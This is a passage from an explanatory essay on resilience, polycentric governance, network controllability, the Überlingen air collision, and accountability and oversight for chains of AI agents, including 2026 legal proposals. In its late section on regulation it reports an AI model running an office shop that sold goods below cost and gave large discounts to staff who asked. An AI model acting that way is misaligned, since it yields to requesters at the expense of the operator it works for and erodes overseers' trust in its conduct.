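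A second Dutch project gave railway signallers information about their own limits. *Resiliencer*, a display designed by Willy Siegel and Jan Maarten Schraagen, showed them early signs that the railway was approaching its limits for performance, workload or safety, and let them trace a sign back to a particular train. A team used it for a week and discussed what it showed for about half an hour after their shifts. Schraagen reports in *Sustained Adaptability* that the signallers increasingly analysed their work and learned things the procedures did not cover. This is a promising way to correct people's beliefs about their own capacity, which are always partly wrong according to the tenth proto-theorem. But Schraagen warns that a week is too short to tell whether the signallers would cope better with surprises over the long term.

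### How far to trust the theory

Woods says the key evidence comes from studies of cases in which people stretched a system to meet a surprise, or in which this ability ran out. Hindsight can bias such studies, as it can with STAMP, because an investigator can nearly always find some reserve that was too small. Comparing successes with failures is better, and Woods cites Meir Finkel's *On Flexibility* (2011), which does this for armies surprised on the battlefield. In a stricter test, researchers would rate the reserves of many similar units in advance, then see which ones cope with surprises.

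People seldom measure the margin of manoeuvre, although they can do so for some physical reserves, such as a grid's remaining ability to absorb reactive power. The margin depends on the kind of surprise. Eight free fire crews are ample for a house fire but no use at a chemical leak if none of them has the right suits. Moerman and colleagues recommend making the margin a performance indicator, but a single number could not cover both the fire and the leak.

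Some internet companies measure their margin by deliberately causing small failures in their own services, even at busy times, and watching how the software and the engineers respond. If a service keeps running after losing one group of servers but not two, the engineers know roughly where its limit is, at least until the software next changes. Hospitals and airlines cannot do this with real patients and passengers, but they can run drills.

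Managers have a more practical objection: reserves cost money even when they aren't needed. Suppose an extra fire crew costs $500,000 a year and would prevent $4 million of damage each time the station would otherwise run short. The crew is worth paying for if shortages happen more than once every eight years on average. But even if the chance of a shortage were one in five every year, there would be about an 11% chance of going ten years without one, and a manager who had seen those ten years could wrongly conclude that the crew wasn't worth the money.

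According to Woods, organisations justify not investing in the ability to handle surprises by saying that surprises are rare, that their record is improving, and that things go badly because somebody broke the rules. He answers that a system can perform better on average while large failures make up a growing share of its problems, because changes that suit expected conditions often make it more fragile in unexpected ones. He also argues that failures would be more frequent if people did not keep preventing them, which they do so smoothly that distant managers never notice.

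The first answer is convincing wherever efficiency comes from removing slack, the first of Hoffman and Woods's trade-offs. The second answer is harder to check, because a year without failures could mean that the reserves worked or that nobody needed them. Woods recommends studying surprises that people handled well. A record of how often staff had to improvise, and what they used, would help to tell these two cases apart.

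Reserves are less wasteful if they can do useful work that can wait. A spare fire crew can inspect buildings and train new recruits until an alarm sounds. But the crew is a reserve only while managers let it drop that work, and they may stop doing so once there is a monthly inspection target to meet.

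## Dividing control among several centres

A spare fire crew can help the next district only if somebody has the authority to send it. If a regional headquarters must approve every loan, its staff need to know how busy each station is and can become saturated too. If the two station chiefs can arrange the loan themselves, control is polycentric, as Woods and Branlat expect it to become in large networks. The idea comes from political science, where researchers had studied it for decades in cities, fisheries and irrigation canals.

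### Sharing a river

In 1961, Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren argued that American metropolitan areas could benefit from having many separate governments with overlapping responsibilities. Elinor Ostrom later studied communities that manage their own shared natural resources. Drawing on this work, *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice* (McGinnis, 2016) defines polycentric governance as an arrangement in which several centres of authority have overlapping jurisdictions, adjust to one another and often make new agreements, and a stable order results that serves both small groups and the whole society. Because this definition requires a good outcome, it excludes overlapping authorities that are only in conflict. A study of whether such an arrangement works should therefore test for a stable order rather than assume one.

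Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) includes among its cases the irrigated land around Valencia in Spain, where farmers have run canals fed by the river Turia for centuries. Every farmer gains by taking more water, but this leaves less for those further down the canal. The farmers on each canal elect an official called a syndic to run it.

The rules depend on how much water there is. When it is plentiful, farmers take what they need. In an ordinary dry season they irrigate in a fixed order, and anyone who is not ready when the water arrives misses a turn. In a severe drought, the crops in greatest need come first, and officials have more say over how long each farmer may irrigate. The syndics decide together which set of rules applies. The farmers agreed on the priorities beforehand, so nobody has to invent new ones during a drought.

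Ostrom compared resources that communities had managed for a long time with others where users had failed to prevent overuse, including two Turkish fisheries. She identified eight conditions that the lasting arrangements tended to share:

| Condition | How Valencia meets it |
|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource | The right to water belongs to particular plots of land |
| The rules suit local conditions | The order of irrigation changes with the water supply |
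| Users can help to change the rules | Farmers elect the syndics and approve the regulations |
| Monitors answer to the users | Guards patrol the canals, and farmers waiting for water watch whoever has it |
| Penalties start small | Most fines are low |
| People can settle disputes cheaply | The syndics hold a water court every Thursday outside the cathedral |
| Outside authorities let users organise | Successive governments have recognised the court |
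| Small units belong to larger ones | Farmers share a canal, and the canals share a river |

When farmers irrigate in turn, monitoring takes little effort, because the next farmer in line is nearby and wants the water. Few automated networks have a similar arrangement. A power plant that absorbs too little reactive power harms its neighbours, but in Spain in 2025 the neighbours' operators could not see when this was happening.

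The conditions come from communities whose members knew each other and expected to share the resource for many years. A court that meets weekly can settle a quarrel over water, but it is too slow to deal with a cascade of tripping relays. According to McGinnis, Ostrom also concluded that self-governing communities were likely to last only within a larger polycentric system that had other ways to make decisions and resolve conflicts. Her cases therefore do not show that local centres can manage alone.

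McGinnis also describes studies of policing in American metropolitan areas, which found that residents of more polycentric areas were more satisfied with their safety and with relations between the police and the community. This is encouraging, but satisfaction is only one measure of policing. He also acknowledges that organising so many groups takes considerable time and effort.

### Fast layers and slow layers

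The psychologist John Flach, who has studied how hospital emergency departments make decisions, describes a polycentric system as having three layers. In the bottom layer, people respond to events and adjust to one another. The middle layer makes plans, and the top layer sets standards and principles. The upper layers mostly set limits for the layers below and leave the details to them. For example, the way a hospital selects, trains and rewards its staff influences which actions staff will consider.

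The layers have different jobs because they act with different delays. Without prediction, a correction has to come within a sixth of a full swing to help, so a fire service with these made-up delays would have the following limits:

| Layer | Delay before it can act | Shortest swing it can reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Crew inside a burning building | 10 seconds | 1 minute |
| Commander outside | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
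| Fire chief and senior staff | 2 months | 1 year |

If the floor starts to give way, the crew have to be free to leave without asking, even if the plan is for them to stay. The commander can move crews between floors as the fire spreads, and the chief can change what all the crews learn in training.

Slower layers can also detect problems that faster ones miss. Suppose a faulty heater causes one house fire in 50. A crew that attends 25 house fires a year will see about one such fire every two years and probably think nothing of it. The chief of a service with 40 such crews gets reports of about 20 a year, which is enough to suggest a pattern.

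An upper layer should usually change its limits more slowly than the layer below can respond. If a crew needs three minutes to lay a hose and the commander chooses a new entrance every two minutes, the crew will never reach the fire. Control engineers similarly tend to make an outer feedback loop several times slower than the loop inside it.

Flach accepts that the mathematics of simple feedback devices cannot model a whole organisation, and claims only that the effects of delay also apply to organisations. That seems reasonable, although experienced people can predict some events and act before the delay matters. His layers resemble the four loops of ECOM, but different people run them and may disagree. The scheme is a guide to who should act first, but somebody still has to decide whose instruction to follow when two arrive together.

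### How many inputs a network needs

Control theorists have a more precise version of the question of how many centres a network requires. They ask how many independent signals somebody must feed into a network to steer all of it. Liu and Barabási's review *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) defines a system as controllable if someone can drive it from any starting state to any other state in finite time. The standard model is:

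ẋ = A*x* + B*u*

Here *x* lists the states of the *N* nodes, A gives the strength of each node's effect on the others, *u* lists the outside signals, and B shows where they enter. The network is controllable if and only if the matrix [B, AB, A²B, …, Aᴺ⁻¹B] has rank *N*. B describes what the signals reach directly, AB what they reach in one step, and so on. A rank of *N* means the signals together can push the network in *N* independent directions.

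This test requires the exact strength of every link, which people rarely know. *Controllability of complex networks* (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, 2011) used a version called structural controllability, which requires only a map of the links. A network that passes this version is controllable for almost all combinations of link strengths.

Their method finds the largest possible set of links in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node, called a maximum matching. A node is matched if one of these links points to it. The number of inputs needed equals the number of unmatched nodes, or one if every node is matched:

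| Network with one-way links | Links in a maximum matching | Unmatched nodes | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of five nodes | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ring of five nodes | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Hub with links to four leaves | 1 | 4 | 4 |

In the chain, each node passes the signal to the next, so one input at the beginning is enough. The hub sends the same signal to all four leaves. If, for example, it raises one leaf by two units whenever it raises another by three, no signal through the hub can set the two independently. Three of the leaves therefore need their own inputs, in addition to the hub's.

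Liu and colleagues found that sparse networks whose links are spread very unevenly across nodes need the most inputs, while dense networks with evenly spread links need few. The nodes that need inputs tend not to be the hubs, contrary to the common assumption that whoever controls the best-connected nodes controls the network.

#### Why one input can be enough

These results assume that a node keeps its state until another node changes it. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, replied that most real nodes change by themselves, as when hot water cools or proteins break down. The model represents this as a link from each node to itself. These links match every node, so a single input can control the whole network if it connects to a set of nodes from which signals can reach all the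 others.

One heater switch can bring two water baths to different target temperatures at the same time. Suppose the switch always warms both baths by the same amount, but the first loses half its extra heat every hour and the second every two hours. Somebody wants the first bath to be 1°C above room temperature at noon and the second 4°C above. Warming both by 16°C from room temperature at eight o'clock achieves this, because by noon the extra heat has halved four times in the first bath and twice in the second.

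However, an hour later the baths are only 0.5°C and 2.8°C above room temperature. Cowan and colleagues point out that reaching a state is different from staying in it. A controller needs at least as many independent inputs as the number of quantities it has to hold at chosen values, so one switch cannot hold both baths at freely chosen temperatures.

The effort can also be enormous. If the second bath loses half its extra heat every 66 minutes, it cools almost as fast as the first, and one switch can hardly separate them:

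| Time for the second bath to lose half its extra heat | One burst of heat | Heating, then cooling at noon |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 16°C, four hours before | 12°C two hours before, then 2°C of cooling |
| 66 minutes | About 4 million °C, 22 hours before | 86°C 90 minutes before, then 29°C of cooling |

Both methods in the bottom row would boil the water in an ordinary room. The baths pass the test for controllability, but nobody could set them this way in practice. Cowan and colleagues therefore think it is more useful to ask whether a network is almost uncontrollable.

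Larger networks have the same problem. *The paradox of controlling complex networks* (2015) reports that steering a network to its target with the fewest possible inputs often takes too much energy. According to Liu and Barabási, the energy grows roughly as *e* raised to the ratio of nodes to inputs. With 100 nodes, cutting the inputs from 50 to 10 would then multiply the energy by about 3,000. Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues (2015), in *Spectrum of controlling and observing complex networks*, found that control is feasible if every node has its own input. *Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks* (2016) finds that, with the same number of inputs, the energy falls exponentially as fewer nodes are steered.

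#### What the theory leaves out about people

These findings are a reason to have many inputs, but inputs are signals, and their number need not match the number of people in control. For example, one computer could send fifty signals, or ten people could vote on one. The theory therefore does not determine how many people should share authority.

It also treats people like any other node. *Controlling complex networks* (2012) gives the example of controlling a social network by changing a few people's opinions. But people may notice that somebody is trying to steer them, and then argue, refuse or stop listening. They also have their own goals and change their connections as they learn whom to trust, so the map of links goes out of date.

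Controllability means being able to bring a network to any state, including disastrous ones, and doesn't require anyone to choose a good target. By contrast, the people who run a grid or a hospital mostly want to keep a few things within safe limits. Two authorities can also choose different targets for the same node, as happened above southern Germany in 2002.

### The collision over Überlingen

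On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were flying towards the same point at 36,000 feet. They collided near Überlingen on Lake Constance, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, explains how two ways of preventing a collision worked against each other.

An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping the aircraft apart. He was working alone at two desks with different radio frequencies while his colleague rested. Technicians had put the radar system into a reduced mode that removed the visual conflict warning, and he did not know the warning was missing. He was also busy with a delayed Airbus and a faulty telephone system.

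Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and instructs the pilots to climb or descend if a collision is likely. When both aircraft have it, their systems give opposite instructions. The controller could not see these instructions on his screen.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | A controller in Karlsruhe gets a warning about the two aircraft but cannot reach Zurich by telephone |
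| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev's crew continue descending and the Boeing's crew begin to descend |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report their descent by radio, but the controller does not take in the message |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

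The Tupolev's crew knew that their instructions conflicted. In the investigators' record of the last minute, one crew member remarks that the system's instruction is to climb, and another answers that the controller is guiding them down. The copilot questioned the descent twice. Meanwhile, the controller saw the Tupolev descending as he had asked, assumed he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus.

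According to the BFU, the controller's order for the Tupolev to descend came too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart, but would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not told the Boeing to descend as well. If the Tupolev's crew had followed TCAS instead, the aircraft would have moved apart vertically and probably would not have collided.

TCAS could reverse its instructions, but only under strict conditions meant to keep it from changing its advice too often and losing pilots' trust. One condition was that the aircraft had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The BFU found that the conditions for a reversal were not met while both aircraft were descending.

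#### Which instruction comes first

The Tupolev's operations manual described following air traffic control and looking out of the window as the most important ways to avoid a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets the worldwide rules, left pilots free to use their best judgement. But ICAO (2002) pointed out in a letter to governments that its training guidance had since 1997 included the instruction to follow TCAS if the two conflicted. The correct instruction therefore existed before the accident, but other documents contradicted it. BFU listed the incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes.

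The same conflict had almost caused two large airliners to collide over Japan in January 2001, in an incident that injured passengers and crew. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) reports that investigators published their report on that incident on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the collision at Überlingen. In Flach's terms, the layer that sets standards was still learning from the first conflict when the second happened.

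ICAO changed its procedures in 2003. The present rule, in UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow the on-board system at once, even if the controller has given a different instruction, unless this would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the one the system indicates. ICAO (2003) also gives priority over TCAS to warnings about stalling, sudden changes in wind and the ground, because pilots who avoid another aircraft could still crash.

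TCAS has priority over the controller because it can respond in time. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after TCAS ordered it and 13 seconds before the collision. A controller who had heard them would have had only those 13 seconds to understand the problem, choose a new instruction and get the Tupolev's crew to carry it out.

The rule also specifies when authority returns to the controller. Once an aircraft deviates from its clearance to follow TCAS, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. The controller becomes responsible again after acknowledging the crew's report that they have resumed their clearance, or after the crew accept a new one. The wording still has a weakness. A controller can lose responsibility before hearing about the manoeuvre, so pilots have to ignore any conflicting orders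 in the meantime. BFU recommended sending TCAS instructions to controllers automatically, which would shorten this period.

### Hierarchy or mutual adjustment

Überlingen gives some support to Leveson's case for hierarchy, on which she built STAMP. *Management by Hierarchical Control versus Mindfulness* (Lintern and Kugler, 2017) notes that analysts who take this view usually trace accidents to loose control from above or poor reports from below. In Zurich, managers had for years let one controller work alone at night. Pilots and controllers could not have resolved conflicting orders by local agreement, because TCAS works properly only if crews everywhere respond the same way.

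Lintern and Kugler give another example, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where eleven workers died in 2010. Senior managers had made no sustained effort to ensure that the crew followed the company's extensive guidelines, and closer supervision might have helped.

The case for mutual adjustment starts from surprises that no rule covers. Woods argues that units survive such surprises when their neighbours notice the strain and lend capacity. Lintern and Kugler draw on Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe's research into mindfulness, meaning staying alert to small signs of trouble and deferring to whoever knows most. The Überlingen collision also supports this view, because the controller in Karlsruhe noticed the danger more than two minutes beforehand and a working telephone might have been enough to prevent the collision.

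They also argue that a limit imposed from above can create a new danger. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted strong locks to cockpit doors to keep attackers out. In March 2015, the copilot of a Germanwings aircraft locked the captain out and deliberately crashed. In another of their examples, after two American railways merged in 1996, managers imposed new procedures without understanding the details of the work. This disrupted operations and appears to have contributed to several accidents.

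These examples do not show which approach is safer overall. Deepwater Horizon's hierarchy was neglected and the merged railway's had poor information, so neither case tests a hierarchy that works as Leveson intends. It is also easy to judge how mindful people were by how things turned out. Lintern and Kugler write that hierarchical control leaves nothing unexpected to the extent that its analysis is complete. But Leveson says that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed that everything can be foreseen and prevented.

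Lintern and Kugler propose combining the two. Managers would insist on a few shared priorities and leave people free to choose how to meet them, within a loose hierarchy that keeps the work orderly. These priorities resemble a commander's intent, and people may misread them in the same way.

Neelam Naikar and colleagues, who study how teams reorganise themselves, have extended the case for mutual adjustment to systems that combine people and AI. They argue that designers should leave open which tasks belong to people and which to machines, because teams facing wildfires or pandemics need to change these roles as events unfold. Designers can work out which people and machines can do each task, rule out unsafe combinations and support the rest. This makes it easier to cover for somebody who is overloaded. But everyone then has to know who holds each task at the moment, which increases the risk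 of a gap or of a clash like the one on the Tupolev, where two authorities held the same task at once.

### Power among the centres

A system can formally have several centres while one of them makes all the important decisions. McGinnis warns that governance can amount to domination if powerful groups make rules for others but are not held to the same restrictions. He lists structural inequality among the typical failures of polycentric systems, and adds that their complexity makes it hard for citizens to find out who is responsible for a bad result.

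Formal shares of authority can misrepresent actual influence. Suppose three depots with 50, 49 and 1 votes decide how to share a pool of vans, and a proposal needs 51 votes to pass. No proposal can pass without the largest depot, which needs support from only one of the others. The depot with 49 votes therefore has no more influence than the depot with one. If the largest depot also writes the software that draws up the proposals, it can keep proposals it dislikes from reaching a vote.

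Hierarchies also have hidden influence. An assistant may decide which reports a manager sees, for example. But an organisation chart at least identifies someone to challenge. When control is dispersed, people can find out who holds power by checking whose objections changed the outcome of past disputes.

McGinnis answers that a truly polycentric system lets people who suffer under one authority turn to another. In Valencia, the syndics of the other canals judge disputes that arise on one canal. Small depots could similarly have the right to appeal to somebody who does not use the vans. Appeals take time, and they protect people only if the second authority is independent of the first.

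### When each arrangement suits

Hierarchy works better when people can analyse the hazards beforehand and everyone has to act in the same way. It also helps when the centres' interests conflict, as when one airline's route delayed other airlines' departures from New York. Mutual adjustment works better when the people nearby know things that a distant manager cannot learn in time and will deal with each other often enough to return favours.

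Mutual adjustment is most practical when coupling is mainly local, so that each centre has only a few others to coordinate with. If each of forty depots has to coordinate with all the others, there are 780 pairs to keep in contact. If each affects only four others, there are 80. A head office needs just 40 connections in either case, but the same few people have to handle all of them.

Time pressure can favour either central or divided control. With a few seconds to act, nobody can negotiate, so people or machines need a rule set in advance. With half an hour, neighbouring fire stations can often arrange a loan faster than a headquarters can find out what they need. With a year, a headquarters can compare reports from every station and decide where to put new crews.

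An organisation can also switch arrangements as conditions change. The aircraft carrier crews that La Porte, Rochlin and Roberts studied set aside the normal chain of command in an emergency. Valencia's farmers do almost the reverse, giving officials more control as a drought worsens. Neighbours compete for scarce water, whereas a fire on a flight deck threatens everyone, and the person nearest may know best how to stop it.

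## Who answers for a network that no one person runs

When several firms share control of a network, somebody it harms may find that every firm followed its own rules and none accepts responsibility. A spear thrower could steer the spear, understand it and answer for the outcome without anyone else. Of these three abilities, answering for the outcome is the most easily lost. A network is under control in that respect only if others can rightly call on somebody to explain what it did.

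Governments and campaigners called for meaningful human control over weapons, but neither policy-makers nor engineers had a detailed theory of what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. Having a person present is not enough, because an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on may lack both the information and the options to change anything.

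### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the way they decided on it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia keeps them indoors while a neighbour needs help outside is not responding to reasons, and a victim of brainwashing is not deciding in their own way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the theory from one person's mind to a system of people and machines.

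Tracking means the system responds to the relevant human reasons and facts. An analyst checks this by asking what the system would have done if those reasons or facts had been different. A good record is not enough to show tracking. One image classifier told wolves from huskies very well, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

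Tracing means that the system's behaviour leads back to at least one person who designed or used it. That person must understand, or at least be in a position to understand, what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The responsible decision may come long before the harm. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving.

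Neither condition requires a good purpose. A commander who seeks an advantage by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war meets both conditions and is clearly culpable. Flemisch and colleagues use "meaningful" more narrowly, and say that a drug dealer has effective but not meaningful control over an attack dog. The wider use is better for identifying who should answer, since a wrongdoer in full control is the easiest person to hold responsible.

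### An order that passes through three firms

Suppose a patient orders a medicine that has to stay cold. Automated agents at three firms handle the order:

| Firm | Its agent's rules | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | Check the prescription and send the order to an approved wholesaler | The agent sent a valid order on Monday morning |
| Wholesaler | Use a box that stays cold for 24 hours, and book the cheapest carrier that promises to reach the address in that time | The box left at 14:00 on Monday with such a carrier |
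| Carrier | Reach the address on time, and if nobody answers, try again the next day | Nobody answered at 11:00 on Tuesday, and the driver delivered the box at 11:00 on Wednesday |

The medicine had been warming for 21 hours when it arrived. It no longer worked, and the patient who took it ended up in hospital, although no agent had broken a rule.

The pharmacist wanted the patient to receive a medicine that worked, but after the missed delivery the chain did not track that reason. The driver would have come back at the same time if the box had contained shoes. The chain did not track the temperature either, because nobody was measuring it. It did track the carrier's wish to complete deliveries cheaply. If the carrier's manager had preferred to return undelivered parcels, the box would have gone back to the wholesaler.

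Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track human reasons but leave open whose. The reasons may come from an operator, a designer or a legislator. The carrier could therefore claim that its part of the chain met this requirement, and anyone who rejects the claim has to argue that a patient's health matters more than the cost of deliveries. That is easy to argue here, but it would be harder if the pharmacy had hidden the contents of the delivery from the carrier to protect the patient's privacy, because the patient has an interest in both health and privacy.

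At first sight, tracing fails too. The pharmacist expected patients to hold her responsible, but assumed that the packaging would last the whole journey. The wholesaler's packing manager knew that the box lasted 24 hours, but had never heard of second attempts. The carrier's manager knew about second attempts, but thought the contents were somebody else's concern. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap in weapons whose programmers know the machine's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the machine.

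The pharmacist might still have been "in a position to understand", since she could have asked what happens when a patient is out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make this check possible. The pharmacist could reasonably have checked one regular carrier, but not hundreds from which the wholesaler's agent chose for each order. In that case, the duty would fall on whoever set up the arrangement.

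### Whether anyone can test the conditions

Critics have said that meaningful human control is ill-defined, ignores the circumstances in which people operate systems, and gives designers no concrete guidance. The criticism is partly justified, because both conditions depend heavily on what counts as "relevant" and "sufficient". But once people agree on a reason and a situation, they can test whether the system tracks that reason. The firms could send 200 dummy parcels to addresses where nobody answers, half of them marked as needing to stay cold. If the carrier's agent schedules the same second attempt for both halves, the chain does not track the need for cold. No test can settle whether saving 95 of the 100 cold parcels would be good enough.

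Veluwenkamp's *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) addressed an ambiguity in the framework. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), he argues that a system should track the reasons that really count for or against an action, even if they don't motivate the people in charge. This undercuts the carrier's defence but creates another difficulty, which Veluwenkamp raised himself. If the patient's health is a reason for everybody, we can't tell who is responsible from the fact that a system tracks it. Baum and colleagues reply that reasons attach to roles. Everyone should care about the patient, but a pharmacist has particular duties to her patients because she is their pharmacist.

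The most practical reply to the charge of vagueness comes from Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, who proposed four properties for designers to build in:

| Property | What it would mean for the medicine |
|---|---|
| An explicit domain covering where the system may operate morally as well as technically | The chain may carry cold medicines only while the box is cold |
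| Compatible pictures of the task among people and AI agents | "Within 24 hours" means delivered, not attempted, to all three firms |
| Ability and authority that match responsibility | If the pharmacist answers for the medicine, she can recall the parcel |
| Explicit links between the agents' actions and people aware of their responsibility | A record names whoever approved the box and the second attempt, and they knew they would answer for it |

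Matching ability, authority and responsibility guards against scapegoating. Nobody should be responsible for more than they have authority over, or have authority over more than they can control. A driver who has stopped paying attention still has the authority to take the wheel but may no longer be able to. A manager who approves an AI system's hiring recommendations without examining them is in much the same position.

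The explicit links have to work in both directions. People should know when they decide something that they will answer for what follows, and an investigator should be able to find the decisions behind any outcome. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition. They arrived at the four properties by brainstorming and illustrated them with automated cars and video job interviews. The list therefore gives designers good questions to ask, but it is not evidence that systems with these properties do less harm.

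### When many people each did a little

Lawyers and philosophers use the term "problem of many hands" for cases where so many small contributions lead to an outcome that nobody seems responsible for it. In the medicine example the problem is smaller than it looks, because each firm could have prevented the harm alone. The pharmacy could have insisted on a recall after a missed delivery, the wholesaler could have used a 48-hour box, and the carrier could have asked before trying again. Each can be fully answerable for its own decision, because responsibility is not a fixed amount that the three must divide.

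Responsibility is harder to assign when no single decision changes the outcome. Suppose 1,000 trading programs each sell 100 contracts at once, and the price collapses if total sales exceed 50,000. Removing any one program would still leave sales of 99,900, so every owner can truthfully say that the collapse would have happened anyway. An investigator then has to look for whoever could have limited the total, such as the staff of the exchange, but some networks have no such person.

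Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would accept that result. They mean tracing mainly as a requirement for designers, who should make sure in advance that some people along the chain can prevent harm and are motivated to do so. If an investigator finds no such person, the network was not under meaningful human control. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) draws the same conclusion for long, indirect chains, however intelligent the system is. On this reading, the problem of many hands is a reason to change such networks rather than the tracing condition.

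Baum and colleagues propose "strict moral answerability" so that there is always someone to ask. The person who deploys an agent must explain and justify the terms on which it acted, even if that person was not at fault. They owe this explanation because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions, but owing it does not in itself mean they deserve blame. Suppliers and employers also have obligations, so Baum and colleagues expect too many responsible people rather than too few, which they consider the easier problem.

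It is easier for an investigator, but perhaps not for the patient. All three managers could give honest explanations that are reasonable but incomplete, and the next parcel would still spoil. Somebody also needs the authority to change the rules where the firms' responsibilities meet.

### What a firm can see, stop or reverse

Who has that authority depends on how the firms are connected. Reid and colleagues divide networks of AI agents into three tiers, according to the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

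| Tier | What an organisation can see | What it can stop or reverse | Who must act beyond that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent | Everything the agents do, if it keeps adequate records | Any agent, and it can restore a saved earlier state | Nobody else, though it may share the work with its AI supplier |
| Federated governance: several organisations under agreed rules | Its own agents, and what the others agree to share | Its own agents, and others only as the rules allow | The other members or whoever runs the shared framework |
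| Open environments: no central authority | Its own agents, and what it can verify about strangers | Its own agents, and it can refuse to deal with others | Many parties together, through public infrastructure and shared standards |

In the medicine example, the missed delivery at 11:00 left three hours before the box began to warm. If one company ran the pharmacy, the warehouse and the vans, a single rule could send the box to a refrigerator. If three firms worked through a shared marketplace, its rules could require carriers to accept recalls and to report missed deliveries at once, since a report at the end of the day would come too late. In an open environment, the pharmacy might never hear about the missed delivery. It could pay for a box that stays cold for three days, restrict its agent to carriers it knows, or help develop a common standard, a form of polycentric control. No one in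 any of the tiers can reverse a dose that the patient has already taken.

Even a single organisation with full authority over a network may not fully understand it. The information behind a decision may be spread across several agents, and when a failure comes from their interaction, investigators find no single faulty step. The people overseeing the network can also have more to check than they can handle. Reid and colleagues recommend recording both the messages each agent received and what it inferred from them.

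They also recommend replacing free text between agents with forms that have required fields. In their example, a contractor asks a company chatbot to arrange a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on in plain text, and the booking agent fills the gaps with assumptions that are usually right, but this time the contractor gets a business-class flight from the wrong airport. With a form, the booking agent would stop at the empty departure airport field and ask. A "must stay cold until" field might similarly have saved the medicine, although somebody would have had to think to include it.

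An organisation can move to another tier without noticing. If the patient orders through a personal AI assistant, even a company that owns the whole delivery chain is dealing with an agent it does not govern. When Reid and colleagues consulted people from industry in mid-2026, they found few systems of deliberately connected agents even inside single organisations, so much of what they say about the wider tiers concerns future systems. They identify gaps that neither single organisations nor voluntary groups can close, but leave governments to decide how to respond.

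### What legal scholars proposed in 2026

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) examined whether the European Union's AI Act can close such gaps. The EU drafted the Act before AI agents came into wide use. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it treats an AI system as a product with clear limits and fairly stable risks, and that it divides duties neatly among the company that provides the model, the one that builds the system and the one that uses it. Most of these duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, and many agents fall outside that class.

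The Act also relies on providers to disclose information to companies further along the chain. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that disclosure solves the problem of many hands, because agents widen the differences in what each company knows. The medicine example suggests another reason. Even if all three firms described their own agents accurately, someone who read only one description would not learn that a 24-hour box was travelling with a carrier that makes second attempts. Gardhouse and colleagues want lawmakers to look beyond individual models and systems to how people use agents in practice.

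They also consider occasional human checks a poor fit for systems meant to run mostly unattended. Their opening example is a small office shop that the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run in 2025. Claude found suitable products and adjusted the stock, but sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to staff who asked. By the end of the month the shop had lost money. No single error explained the loss, so a supervisor checking one sale at a time could easily have missed the problem.

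Regular inspections find such patterns, but only after they have done some damage. If a firm ships one order a minute and a bad rule spoils one in every hundred, a weekly review may come after about 100 patients have received spoiled medicine. Baum and colleagues also object that reviewing the overall pattern comes too late for harms that become visible only once they have built up, while approving every action would remove the benefit of using an agent.

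Baum and colleagues propose that whoever deploys the agent should write down beforehand its purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh and the conditions under which it must hand a decision to a person. For the medicine, one such condition might be a missed delivery of anything that has to stay cold. The deployer later inspects what the agent did and revises the document. They think a firm that cannot properly inspect its agent's behaviour should postpone using the agent in high-risk work.

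This is sound advice for a single firm, but their main example is a researcher whose agent handles her correspondence. Three firms would have to agree on one document, or at least on the parts that affect each other. It may not occur to anyone to write the condition until a missed delivery has spoiled something, in which case one patient is harmed before the document is revised.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) focuses on the time between an agent's action and a legal decision about it. Existing technical protocols can show that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly authorized it to act. Courts settle such questions slowly and after the fact, if at all. Blycha and colleagues call this the legal attribution gap and note that it also leaves unclear who owns the data and income that agents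 produce.

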